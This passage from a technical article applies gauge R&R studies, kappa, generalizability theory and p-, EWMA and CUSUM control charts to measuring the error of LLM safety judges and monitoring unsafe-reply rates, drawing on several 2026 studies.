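%GRR = √(0.40 / 1.00) ≈ 0.63, or 63 percent.

Both figures are correct, but the 63 percent compares standard deviations, so it isn't a share of the total. On the same scale the figure for the items is 77 percent, and the two add up to 140 percent. As Ermer points out in *Improved Gage R&R Measurement Studies*, standard deviations combine like the sides of a right triangle, so errors with a standard deviation of 3 and part differences with a standard deviation of 4 give readings with a standard deviation of 5. In one data set that Ermer analyzed, AIAG's percentages for equipment, appraisers and parts added up to 130.62 percent.

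AIAG also computes the number of distinct categories, which is roughly how many groups of parts the gauge can reliably tell apart:

1.41 × √0.60 / √0.40 ≈ 1.7.

AIAG rounds this down to 1 and recommends at least 5, so a single rating in the example can't reliably sort the replies into even two levels of harm.

Under AIAG's guidelines, a %GRR below 10 percent is generally acceptable, one between 10 and 30 percent may be acceptable depending on the use and the cost of improvement, and one above 30 percent is unacceptable. The judges in the example are well above the upper limit. As shares of variance, the same limits are 1 and 9 percent. SPC for Excel's *Acceptance Criteria for Measurement Systems Analysis (MSA)* (2018) found no justification for either limit, and Ermer's summary of the AIAG method puts the upper %GRR limit at 20 percent instead of 30. Wheeler proposed a rival scheme that rates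 gauges by how well they reveal changes in a process. It would rate the example's judges "second class", which still means a better than 88 percent chance of catching a large shift within ten samples on a control chart.

In a reply to readers of *Problems With Gauge R&R Studies* (2011), Wheeler recalled presenting most of these criticisms to an AIAG group in 1992, receiving an award and seeing very little change. AIAG does warn against using the thresholds alone, partly because a supplier can lower %GRR by including parts that vary more than those the process makes. A tester could do the same by replacing borderline replies with flagrantly harmful and obviously harmless ones. If that raised the item variance from 0.60 to 3.60, %GRR would fall from 63 to 32 percent without any change in the judges. The measurement error variance of 0.40 is more likely to hold for other sets of replies, though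 it could also change with a different mix.

### Asking the model again is a destructive test

Sending a probe to the model again is like crashing a second car, because each judge then rates a new reply. For destructive tests, such as pulling a weld apart to find its strength, AIAG's manual suggests using a batch of nearly identical parts as a stand-in for one part, or splitting a specimen into portions. The pieces still differ a little, so the scatter of the readings gives only an upper limit on the measurement error:

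observed variance = repeatability + variance between the pieces.

Replies to the same probe are like pieces from one batch, but they can differ a great deal. Suppose one judge rates a new reply to the same probe each time, and the ratings have a variance of 0.50. When the judge rescores stored replies, its repeated ratings of the same reply have a variance of 0.20. The other 0.30 comes from differences between the replies, as this judge sees them. A tester who took the whole 0.50 for judge error might pay for a more consistent judge, which could reduce the variance by at most 0.20.

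Unlike a weld that is destroyed by testing, a reply can be judged repeatedly, so the tester can collect several replies to each probe and have every judge rate each reply more than once. The judges are then crossed with the replies, while the replies are nested within the probes, because the third reply to one probe is unrelated to the third reply to another. This design separates three sources of variation: differences between probes, the model's randomness and the judges' error. Only the judges' error belongs to the gauge. The model's randomness would remain even with a perfect judge, and the behavior rate averages over it.

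*MÖVE* (2026), a test of language models for the German public sector, checked a judge's repeatability separately. The judge, GPT-4o mini, scored 200 instances per task ten times each, in independent calls. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the mean scores were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide, depending on the measure. These intervals are narrow compared with the spread across all the tested models, but similar to the typical gap between neighboring models in the ranking. Measuring how far a different judge would disagree takes a separate comparison.

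### Whether wording belongs to the gauge

The judge's instructions are clearly part of the gauge. Whether the wording of the probes is also part of it depends on what the tester wants to claim. For example, a model might reply unsafely to 2 percent of requests when the user asks directly, and to 30 percent of the same requests when the user presents them as fiction.

If the claim is about users' requests, the wording is part of what is being measured. If users choose the fictional version 10 percent of the time, the behavior rate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8 percent. A tester who wants to know how the model handles the underlying requests, and regards the two versions as equally good ways of asking, averages the two rates equally and gets 16 percent. For that tester, the gap between the versions is variation in the instrument, which more wordings would help average out. A tester studying whether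 disguises work would report the 28-point gap as the result.

Holding the wording fixed makes a test more repeatable and is reasonable when comparing two versions of a model. But it leaves out variation that will occur in use, because users will word their requests differently. AIAG lists eliminating real sources of variation from the study as another way for a supplier to get a low %GRR. A tester who uses one wording should therefore claim a rate only for that wording, or add an allowance for others.

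### Fixed and random judges

Judges can be treated as a random or a fixed factor. A factor is random if its levels stand for a larger population, and the study estimates how much members of that population vary. It is fixed if only the levels in the study matter, and the study estimates each level's deviation. The analysis in AIAG's manual treats both parts and appraisers as random. Wheeler objects that the manual simply assumes this for appraisers. In a comment on Wheeler's 2011 article, Michael Petrovich, who had looked at thousands of industrial measurement systems, argued that estimating the bias between particular operators is often more useful.

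The assumption that judges are a random sample is especially doubtful for judge models. A factory with dozens of inspectors can draw three at random, but a tester usually picks three well-known models, perhaps trained on much of the same text, and it isn't clear what population they represent. If the test will always use the same judge, it is natural to treat that judge as fixed.

This choice changes the result. Suppose the certificate in the example names one judge. That judge's overall harshness becomes a constant, and its consistent differences from other judges on particular replies become part of the measured variation between replies. The variance between replies is then 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75, and only the repeat variance of 0.20 counts as error. The error share falls from 40 to 21 percent, and %GRR from 63 to 46 percent. These figures fall because the claim has narrowed from how harmful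 judges in general would rate the replies to how harmful this judge rates them, not because the judge has improved. If the provider retires that model, nobody can check the narrower claim again.

### Pass/fail labels and kappa

Most safety judges give a label instead of a rating. Factories use similar gauges that only accept or reject a part, and evaluate them with an attribute agreement study. In AIAG's example, three inspectors each judged 50 parts three times. Comparing inspectors A and B trial by trial gives 150 pairs of decisions. Both rejected the part 44 times, both accepted it 97 times, and they disagreed 9 times, so they agreed 94 percent of the time.

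Some of that agreement would happen by chance. A rejected 50 of the 150 and B rejected 47, so two inspectors who rejected parts at random at those rates would agree 56 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that the inspectors actually achieved:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.94 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.86.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By AIAG's rule of thumb, values above 0.75 are good and values below 0.40 are poor.

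Kappa depends heavily on how common the unsafe replies are. Suppose two judges each catch 95 percent of unsafe replies and wrongly flag 2 percent of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. The table shows the results when these judges label two sets of replies.

| | Half of the replies are unsafe | 1 percent are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50.0% | 94.3% |
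| Kappa | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Flagged replies that are really unsafe | 98% | 32% |

The judges are equally accurate in both columns. They agree more often in the second, but kappa drops from good to poor because two judges who label nearly everything safe would agree on most replies by chance. The low value is still a useful warning, since two thirds of the flags are false alarms. But it mainly reflects the mix of replies, so a tester who replaced the judges because of it could end up with worse ones.

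Variance shares have the same weakness because, for two judges like these, kappa equals the share of the label variance that lies between replies. The apparent measurement error therefore rises from 13 to 70 percent of the variance as unsafe replies become rare. Pass/fail labels also break the assumption that every item has the same repeat variance. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the noise in a single pass/fail score as P(1 − P), where P is the probability of a pass. A single repeatability figure averages variances that can differ widely, so it can misstate the noise for individual replies. For example, a reply that the judge flags half the time has a repeat variance of 0.25, while one that it flags 1 percent of the time has a variance of about 0.01.

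A random sample of mostly safe replies can also make a poor judge look good. AIAG notes that if a process makes parts well inside the limits, the inspectors will agree on all of them, because none are hard to judge. Its remedy is a "salted sample", with extra parts from near the limits. A safety tester can likewise add unsafe and borderline replies. This also provides more unsafe replies to test the judge on, since a random sample of 500 replies with a 1 percent unsafe rate would contain only about five.

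The salted sample should give separate catch and false-alarm rates for each kind of reply, and the tester can weight these rates by how common each kind is in use. AIAG offers guidelines for misses and false alarms, but says they rest on individual "beliefs" about what is acceptable, and that the final criteria should depend on the consequences of an error.

### More than two sources of variation

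Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational testing, extends the gauge study to any number of sources of variation, called facets. In an AI evaluation, these could include judges, wordings, days and repeated runs. A G-study first estimates the variance components, and a D-study then uses them to choose a design for later measurements.

In the harm-rating example, suppose the budget allows three ratings per reply. If one judge gives all three, the error variance of the average is

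0.05 + 0.15 + 0.20 / 3 ≈ 0.27,

because repeating the judge leaves its harshness and its settled reactions unchanged. If three judges give one rating each, all three components shrink:

(0.05 + 0.15 + 0.20) / 3 ≈ 0.13.

The error share is 31 percent with one judge and 18 percent with three. With unlimited ratings from one judge, it would still be 25 percent. If the tester only wants to rank the replies, a judge that lowers every score by the same amount doesn't change the order, so the judge component of 0.05 drops out of the calculation.

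The theory also requires the tester to name the object of measurement, the thing whose differences count as real. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that earlier applications to language models chose the item, as the example here does. A study designed that way measures how well judges tell one reply from another, which is a question of label quality. A developer who wants to know which of several models is safer should make the model the object instead. Differences between items then cancel out if every model answers the same items. The component that interferes with the comparison is the model-by-judge interaction, such as a judge's preference for one model's style.

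Adding items doesn't reduce the interaction between model and judge. Suppose the true variance between models is 4 and the model-by-judge variance is 1. With one judge, real differences between models make up at most 4 / (4 + 1) = 80 percent of the variance in their average scores, however many items the test has. With four judges, the limit rises to 4 / (4 + 1/4), or 94 percent. *Ask Which, Not How Good* also ran every combination of model, item and judge three times, because a single run can't separate the interaction of all three from noise.

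### Consistent judges can be wrong

A gauge study compares readings with each other, so it detects only errors that vary. If every judge in the example added one point to every rating, all four mean squares would stay the same. The study can show that one judge is harsher than another, but not which of them is right.

Finding bias requires a reference value from outside the study. JMP's *Measurement Systems Analysis* describes an automated tool that measured five parts three times each. A more accurate but destructive method then measured the same parts. The tool was significantly off for four of the five, and its error depended on the part's size. Similarly, a safety judge could be right about clearly unsafe replies but biased on borderline ones, and averaging its bias over all replies would hide the difference.

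Some biases can be detected without a reference. A judge that compares two answers may favor whichever comes first, and do so with perfect consistency. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that if the better answer comes first half the time, this bias doesn't shift the judge's average verdict toward either answer. Swapping the order reveals the bias, because the judge then picks the other answer. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore measures accuracy, reversals after a swap and the correlation between judges' errors separately, instead of combining them into one reliability score.

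That correlation limits how much a larger panel can reduce error. In the D-study above, three judges have a third of the error of one, which is true only if their mistakes are independent. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, warn that models with similar training may agree for the same wrong reason. They tested panels of 5 to 17 judge models on five benchmarks, and the majority was wrong on 19 to 37 percent of items. The highest figure comes from LLMBar, a set of comparisons designed to mislead judges. On Chatbot Arena, 17 judges were wrong 34 percent of the time, but the reference there is human preference, so some of those errors may be matters of taste.

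Ba and colleagues adapted the gauge model to estimate which verdicts to distrust. It splits each judge's confidence in an answer into the panel's shared preference, the judge's own leanings and the effect of changes such as a swapped order or a stricter rubric. An item gets a high risk score if the panel has no clear preference, if individual judges are unsure or disagree with the others, or if the verdict is sensitive to those changes. Keeping only the half of items with the lowest risk scores cut the error rate from 23 to 6 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but only from 37 to 24 percent on LLMBar.

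The method is cheap because it needs no correct answers, but its estimate for each item is only the panel's consensus. If all the judges confidently made the same error under every change the tester tried, the error would look like a reliable verdict. The tester needs labels from outside the panel to catch it. For qualities that no instrument can measure, AIAG recommends having experts decide beforehand which samples are good. Experts on harmful content also disagree with each other, so their labels need their own agreement study before they can serve as the reference.

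## How much judges, prompts and setups add to the error

The harm-rating example used made-up variance components. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) estimated real ones for AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Messing is affiliated with MLCommons.

### A crossed study of safety labels

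Messing took 36 AILuminate prompts, three from each of 12 hazard categories such as hate speech and self-harm, and collected one reply to each prompt from each of four well-known models. Dropping three refusals left 141 replies. Three other models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) judged whether each reply was safe. Each judge labeled every reply eight times under each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. The experiment produced 50,760 labels and cost about $12.

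The tested models answered each prompt only once, so the study measures variation in the judging and not in the models' behavior. Messing analyzed the labels with two statistical models, a linear one and a logistic one, which gave these shares of the variance:

| Source of variation | Linear | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| Reply-by-judge interaction | 44.2% | 87.0% |
| Repeats | 28.5% | 1.8% |
| Replies within a hazard category | 17.9% | 7.2% |
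| Hazard categories | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Reply-by-wording interaction | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| Everything else | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The reply-by-judge interaction is the largest component in both columns. The judges rated 94 percent of the replies safe overall and agreed on most of them, but they consistently disagreed about a few borderline replies, often over whether a refusal was adequate. The interaction still made up 33 to 45 percent of the variance when Messing left out any one of the three judges, so no single judge was responsible for it.

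Stronger judges didn't agree more. On a subset of 24 replies, the interaction accounted for 61 percent of the variance with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as judges, and 24 percent with the original three judges. For the original judges, it was 44 percent on the full set, so these percentages depend heavily on which replies the judges see.

The wording of the judges' instructions mattered little, but Messing treats the estimate of its effect as a lower bound because a Claude model paraphrased the instructions, and its versions may resemble each other more than instructions by different researchers would. The estimate also doesn't cover rewording the requests themselves. Messing's closest evidence on that is from MMLU, where three models answered 200 multiple-choice questions in five wordings each. Wording accounted for 0.5 percent of the variance by itself and 7.6 percent through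 its interaction with particular questions. But paraphrasing an exam question is a much milder change than disguising a harmful request as fiction.

### Why the share is 44 or 87 percent

The linear model treats each label as 0 or 1 and measures differences in percentage points. The logistic model measures them in log odds, which stretch the scale near 0 and 100 percent. Two judges that call a reply safe 99 and 99.9 percent of the time differ by only 0.9 points, but their odds, 99 to 1 and 999 to 1, differ by a factor of about ten.

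The logistic model also sets the variance between repeats to π²/3, or about 3.3, whatever the data. The other components therefore look enormous when judges rarely change their labels. From the shares in the table, the standard deviation of the interaction is

√(3.3 × 87.0 / 1.8) ≈ 13 log-odds units,

which describes judges that almost always give the same reply the same label, even when they disagree with each other about it.

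An unsafe rate is an average of zeros and ones, so the linear components are the right ones for computing its standard error. The 44 and 87 percent shares both depend on the benchmark's safe rate as well as on the judges, so Messing warns against applying them to a benchmark with a different safe rate. Kappa changes with the mix of replies for much the same reason.

### Which errors more probes reduce

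Suppose m judges each label the same n replies once. In the notation of the gauge study, the variance of the average label is

Var = V(I)/n + V(IJ)/(nm) + V(R)/(nm) + V(J)/m.

More replies shrink the first three terms. Among these, the interaction V(IJ) shrinks because a judge that is too harsh on some replies is too lenient on others, and these errors average out. More replies don't shrink V(J), the variation in the judges' overall harshness. If a tester uses only one judge, that judge's harshness shifts every label in the same direction. The wording of the judge's instructions has the same effect if the tester uses only one version.

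For example, suppose the average judge would label 4 percent of a model's replies unsafe, and judges' rates have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. A tester picks one judge at random and computes an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval. With 500 probes, the interval contains the average judge's rate about 80 percent of the time. That falls to about 40 percent with 5,000 probes and 14 percent with 50,000, because adding probes reduces the error slightly but narrows the interval much more.

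Messing simulated the same effect with several omitted sources of error, and the coverage of ordinary intervals fell from 45 percent with 20 items to 5 percent with 2,000. Messing rescaled the components to make the effect easy to see, so these figures don't describe a typical benchmark.

The AILuminate labels give a more realistic figure. The three judges, five wordings and three temperatures make 45 combinations, each a test that somebody might have run. Messing computed an ordinary interval for each combination and found that 80 percent of them contained the average over all 45, compared with 93 percent of intervals that allowed for the choice of judge and wording. When judges rated the political ideology of texts on a five-point scale, only 49 percent of ordinary intervals contained the overall average. These results are rough because they rest on three judges. The 80 percent figure is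 probably also too high, because every combination used the same replies, and a new test would add variation by drawing different ones.

Messing then used the components to project the error of other designs:

- Doubling the number of replies would cut the variance of the average by 38.7 percent. If all the error shrank with more replies, the cut would be 50 percent, so about 23 percent of the variance comes from sources that more replies can't reduce.
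- Using one judge instead of three would raise the variance by 106 percent.
- Five more repeats of each label would cut it by less than 0.1 percent.
- Going from one judge and one wording to three of each would cut the standard error by 49 percent, at nine times the cost. The full design would cut it only slightly further, at 120 times the cost.

A tester can estimate the components with a small pilot. In the ideology study, a $16 pilot with 30 items identified the same main sources of error as the full $75 experiment, although it underestimated the variance by about a quarter for one of the two scoring formats.

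Differences between setups also let a developer choose the one that gives the best result. In a simulation based on the safety data, a developer who tried ten configurations and reported the best result would gain about 6 points, more than the 5 percent limit in the refusal test. The developer therefore has to commit to a judge and its instructions before seeing any results. Averaging over several judges would also reduce the possible gain.

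### Why Kaplan found so little judge error

In the drift study, Kaplan attributed only 2 to 16 percent of the noise to the classifier. Messing's judges appear to add far more error, but most of the difference disappears when the two studies measure the same thing.

Kaplan estimated the classifier's share of the error by having it label the same 600 replies twice, and the two labels matched 98.5 percent of the time. This measures repeatability, as does the 28 percent for repeats in Messing's study. With 94.2 percent of labels safe, the variance of a single label is 0.942 × 0.058 ≈ 0.055, and 28 percent of that is about 0.015. Two labels of the same reply by the same judge then differ about 2 × 0.015 = 3 percent of the time, so Messing's judges repeated their own labels about 97 percent of the time, nearly as often as Kaplan's classifier. Kaplan's calculation used one judge, so it has no counterpart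 to the 44 percent for disagreement between judges.

The totals also include different sources of noise. Kaplan's includes the tested models' randomness, which made up most of the noise. Messing's judges labeled stored replies, so Messing's total excludes that randomness, which would have made the judges' share smaller.

The models' share of the error comes from comparing the labels of two independent sets of replies, so it also includes some of the classifier's consistent mistakes. If the classifier always misreads a certain phrase and only one set contains it, the resulting difference counts as the model's randomness.

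The studies also estimate different quantities. Messing estimates an absolute rate that should hold across judges, while Kaplan estimates a change between two versions under one judge. If a judge adds one point to both versions' unsafe rates, the difference between them stays the same. Messing similarly notes that an effect that shifts all scores by the same amount matters when comparing a score with a threshold but cancels out when ranking models.

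Only a constant shift cancels completely. If a judge has the same catch rate and false-alarm rate for both versions, then

measured change = (catch rate − false-alarm rate) × true change.

Kaplan's classifier raised no false alarms on a set of correct medical answers, but it caught only 77 percent of harmful answers. So when it labeled 42 percent of a model's medical answers harmful, the true share was probably closer to 42 / 0.77 ≈ 55 percent. The classifier would get the direction of a change right but understate its size by about a quarter.

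A judge can miss a change if the new version fails in a way that the judge doesn't recognize. Kaplan acknowledges this, and Messing's analysis also omits interactions between the tested model and the judge. A second judge from a different model family is a useful check on any comparison between versions, even if most of the budget goes to more questions. The choice of judge matters much more for a certificate with a maximum unsafe rate, because a harsh or lenient judge moves the measured rate toward or away from the limit.

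### Finding the verdicts to distrust

Messing's components describe a whole test, but a tester may also want to know which individual verdicts to send to a human. The method that Ba and colleagues adapted from gauge studies gives each verdict a risk score. Each judge chooses between two answers, and the method models the log odds that it picks the first:

log odds = a × q + b + d + k + noise.

Here q is the panel's shared preference on this item, a is how strongly the judge follows that preference, and b is the judge's own leaning. The term d is the shift across the whole panel when the tester swaps the answers or changes the rubric, and k is how much this judge departs from that shift.

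After estimating these quantities on half of the items, the method predicts each judge's response to a new item from the responses of the others. It then ranks the item against a reference set on the three warning signs: an unclear preference, unsure or dissenting judges, and sensitivity to changes. In one case, four out of five judges chose the wrong answer. The item ranked at the 98.3rd, 96.7th and 83.3rd percentiles, so its risk score was

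1 − ∛(0.017 × 0.033 × 0.167) ≈ 0.955 out of 1.

Across five benchmarks, a randomly chosen wrong verdict had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one 70 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best simpler measure, based on the panel's average confidence, reached 67 percent. Among the half of verdicts with the lowest risk scores, 14.7 percent were wrong, compared with 17.4 percent when the simpler measure was used to select the half.

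The method has a larger advantage when the judges agree. Ba and colleagues compared right and wrong verdicts that had the same votes from the same judges, so vote counts could not distinguish them. The risk score still ranked the wrong verdict as riskier 69 percent of the time, compared with 61 and 62 percent for two measures of the judges' confidence. On one Chatbot Arena item, every judge chose the answer that people had rejected. The item got a risk score of 0.967 because it was extremely sensitive to the order of the answers.

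On LLMBar, the benchmark designed to mislead judges, the method did little better than guessing when the panel was at least 80 percent confident. None of the five benchmarks tested judgments of safety, so the method's accuracy on safety labels is unknown. The method can help a tester decide which verdicts to review first, but people still need to check a random sample of the low-risk ones.

### Consistency and validity in larger studies

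In the largest 2026 judge study covered here, *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments in 118 runs. They ran all judges at temperature 0, compared the verdicts with reference labels, repeated some of the tests three to five times, and showed pairs of answers in both orders.

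Two judges, Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, would have passed a repeatability study, with test-retest reliability above 0.95, but both were strongly biased toward one position. Since each pair appeared in both orders, an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Qwen chose one position 69 percent of the time and Gemini Flash about 62 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same family as Flash, was almost exactly balanced.

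The study also found that raw agreement with people was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between answers. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9 percent of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for the gap, probably explains only part of it. With two equally common labels, 84.9 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Much of the rest of the gap may arise because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie.

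A judge's rank on one benchmark poorly predicted its rank on another. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where the labels depend on objective correctness. A tester who picks a judge for its agreement with people's preferences therefore still has to validate it on replies like those in the safety test.

Asking a consistent judge to vote several times doesn't fix its mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that errors in repeated votes on LLMBar had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for judges from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Using five votes instead of one therefore raised the smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 percent. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. More accurate judges were less sensitive to the order of the answers,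 but MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts when the order was reversed.

A much smaller experiment shows that a judge can be highly repeatable but inaccurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judge models each score 300 replies three times, from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3 percent of the replies, and Qwen 2.5 7B for 92.3 percent. But their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine human raters, who agreed closely with each other. Llama's scores were also 23 points too high on average. The replies came from a tiny version of GPT-2, an early language model, so these figures may not apply to modern judges and replies.

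### Computing resources as a source of error

Two laboratories can use the same model, probes and scoring rules and still get different results because their computers differ. In February 2026, Anthropic measured this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark on which AI agents carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the fewest computing resources. If resources had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur less than 1 percent of the time.

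Anthropic compared six resource configurations, according to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026). Extra resources, up to about three times the specified amount, mainly prevented spurious failures, such as crashes when a task briefly needed more memory than the limit allowed. Beyond that point, they helped agents solve tasks they couldn't solve before.

A crash caused by a tight memory limit is a measurement error, and the tester should prevent it. More generous resources, however, change what the agent can do. A test with little memory is therefore weak evidence of how the agent would behave with more, and the certificate should state the resources used.

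To interpret a difference between laboratories, a tester also needs to know how much scores vary within one. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. Scores based on one run per task had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points, even at temperature 0. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of at least √2 × 1.5 ≈ 2.1 points. If Terminal-Bench scores vary by a similar amount, Anthropic's 6-point gap is nearly three standard deviations, while a 3-point gap could easily be noise. *Infrastructure configuration affects agentic coding evals as much as model capability*, a summary of Anthropic's work, advises skepticism about differences below 3 points unless the configuration is documented.

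Benchmark designers can remove some of this variation. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team followed Anthropic's method, running the tasks with ample resources and then choosing limits that didn't affect the scores. The new version has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

Anthropic's figures come from a capability test, where a crash lowers the score, but in a safety test a crash can make the agent look safer. Suppose an agent would complete a harmful task in 5 percent of runs, but a tenth of all runs crash first and the tester counts them as safe. The measured unsafe rate is then 4.5 percent. The tester should therefore report crashes separately and rerun the affected tasks with enough resources.

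Results can also vary between machines in tests without agents. The 3-point variation between servers in Kaplan's study was almost as large as the 3.2-point change the most comparable test could reliably detect. Running both versions on the same server keeps this variation out of a comparison, but estimating an absolute rate requires measurements from several servers.

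## Control charts for a behavior rate

The standard control chart for a proportion, such as the unsafe rate in a daily safety test, is the p-chart.

### Building a p-chart

Suppose the developer draws 500 fresh probes at random from a large pool each day, sends each one once, and has the same judge label the replies. During a baseline period of 30 days, the judge labels 600 of the 15,000 replies unsafe. The center line of the chart is therefore 4 percent. The control limits lie three standard errors either side:

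limits = 0.04 ± 3 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 500) = 0.04 ± 0.026,

or about 1.4 and 6.6 percent. In whole replies, the chart signals on any day with 34 or more unsafe replies, or with 6 or fewer.

The developer first checks the baseline days against these limits. If a day falls outside them and has a known cause, such as a server fault, the developer drops that day and recalculates the limits. The developer then keeps the limits fixed and begins monitoring. University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart*, a guide to statistics software, calls these two stages "initial studies" and "control to standard". Recalculating the limits every day could hide a slow rise in the unsafe rate, because the center line would rise too.

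A point below the lower limit also needs investigation. The model may have become safer, or the judge may have stopped recognizing some unsafe replies. The control limits do not depend on the developer's requirement of 5 percent. If the true rate were 4 percent, the measured rate would exceed 5 percent by chance on about one day in nine.

A short baseline makes the limits unreliable. After 30 days, the center line has a standard error of 0.16 percentage points. If the center line were one standard error too low, at 3.84 percent, the upper limit would fall to 6.4 percent. False alarms would then occur about every 240 days on average, compared with every 420 days if the center line were correct.

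### Average run length

The average run length is the mean number of points plotted before the chart signals. The software company SAS advises in its guidance on chart design that it should be long when the process is on target and short when the process has shifted. For normally distributed data, a point falls outside three-sigma limits by chance 0.27 percent of the time, so the average run length on target is 1 / 0.0027 ≈ 370 points. The 420 days above is longer because unsafe replies are counted in whole numbers and the distribution of the count is slightly skewed.

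If the true unsafe rate rises from 4 to 6 percent, each day has about a 25 percent chance of producing 34 or more unsafe replies. The average run length is therefore 1 / 0.25 = 4 days, but the wait varies a lot, and one time in ten the chart takes more than eight days to signal. The timing of false alarms also varies a lot, so a chart with an in-control average run length of 370 days still has about a 24 percent chance of a false alarm in its first 100 days.

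The p-chart is much slower to detect a smaller change. If the rate rises only to 5 percent, the average wait for a signal is about 22 days, because a single day's result must cross the limit. Results slightly above the center line don't trigger a signal, even if they continue for three weeks.

### EWMA and CUSUM charts

Two other charts detect small lasting shifts sooner by combining evidence from many days. S. W. Roberts introduced the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart in 1959. Each point is a weighted average of today's rate x and yesterday's point:

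z(t) = λ x(t) + (1 − λ) z(t − 1),

where z starts at the center line and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The weight of an old result shrinks by a factor of 1 − λ each day. Averaging also makes z less variable than the daily rate, so the limits can be narrower:

limits = center line ± 3σ √[ λ / (2 − λ) × (1 − (1 − λ)²ᵗ) ],

where σ is the standard error of one day's rate. Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* explains that a λ near 1 gives almost the same chart as plotting each day separately, while a λ near 0 spreads the weight over a long history. Successive points share most of their data, so a run of several high points on an EWMA chart is weaker evidence than the same run on a p-chart.

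The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the daily excess over the center line:

C(t) = max(0, C(t − 1) + x(t) − center line − k).

The chart signals when C exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting the allowance k every day keeps routine variation from building up, and the sum restarts from zero whenever it would turn negative. A second sum can track decreases. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift that the chart should detect, because this detects the shift soonest among CUSUM charts with the same in-control average run length. A common default is k = 0.5σ. The software company SigmaXL calculates that h must then be about 4.77σ to match a three-sigma chart's in-control average run length of 370 points.

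In the refusal test, σ is 0.88 points, so k is 0.44 and h is 4.2. The table shows both charts, with λ = 0.25, for a hypothetical week after the true rate has risen to 5 percent.

| Day | Unsafe replies | Daily rate (%) | EWMA (%) | EWMA upper limit (%) | CUSUM (limit 4.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 5.4 | 4.35 | 4.66 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 23 | 4.6 | 4.41 | 4.82 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 25 | 5.0 | 4.56 | 4.90 | 1.68 |
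| 4 | 29 | 5.8 | 4.87 | 4.94 | 3.04 |
| 5 | 22 | 4.4 | 4.75 | 4.97 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 26 | 5.2 | 4.86 | 4.98 | 3.76 |
| 7 | 28 | 5.6 | 5.05 | 4.98 | 4.92 |

No single day comes near the p-chart's limit of 6.6 percent, but both of the other charts signal on day 7. On average, the CUSUM chart would take about 8 days to detect a rise to 5 percent, compared with 22 for the p-chart. For a rise to 6 percent, the CUSUM chart would take about 3 days and the p-chart about 4.

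A team led by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration saw a similar difference in a simulation with medical scans, reported in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024). They fed an image monitor 100 CT images a day for 60 days and, halfway through, raised the share taken from the wrong angle from at most 1 percent to between 3 and 5 percent. The CUSUM chart signaled two days after the change. The three-sigma chart signaled once, on day 37, and then returned to normal, so an operator might have dismissed the signal as a fluke. In another of their simulations, which mixed children's X-rays with adults', the CUSUM chart detected the change quickly but had already raised several false alarms.

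### The price of fewer false alarms

Raising a chart's threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) measured this trade-off on models that predict patients' medical risks. All the patients were synthetic, so the results describe the monitoring method, not any real clinic. A CUSUM chart tracked the difference in the models' error rates between patients with commercial insurance and patients with Medicaid or no insurance. Each point covered a window of 1,200 patients. The simulation ran 48 times, once for each of 16 diseases in three separately generated populations. In each run, it made the models worse for patients with Medicaid or no insurance at window 20.

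| Threshold h | Shifts detected, out of 48 | Mean delay (windows) | False alarms | In-control average run length (windows) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4σ | 41 | 1.46 | 59 | 10 |
| 6σ | 40 | 2.50 | 27 | 21 |
| 8σ | 38 | 2.87 | 11 | 52 |

Doubling the threshold cut false alarms by more than 80 percent, but the chart missed three more shifts. The mean delay excludes missed shifts, so it understates how much a high threshold weakens detection.

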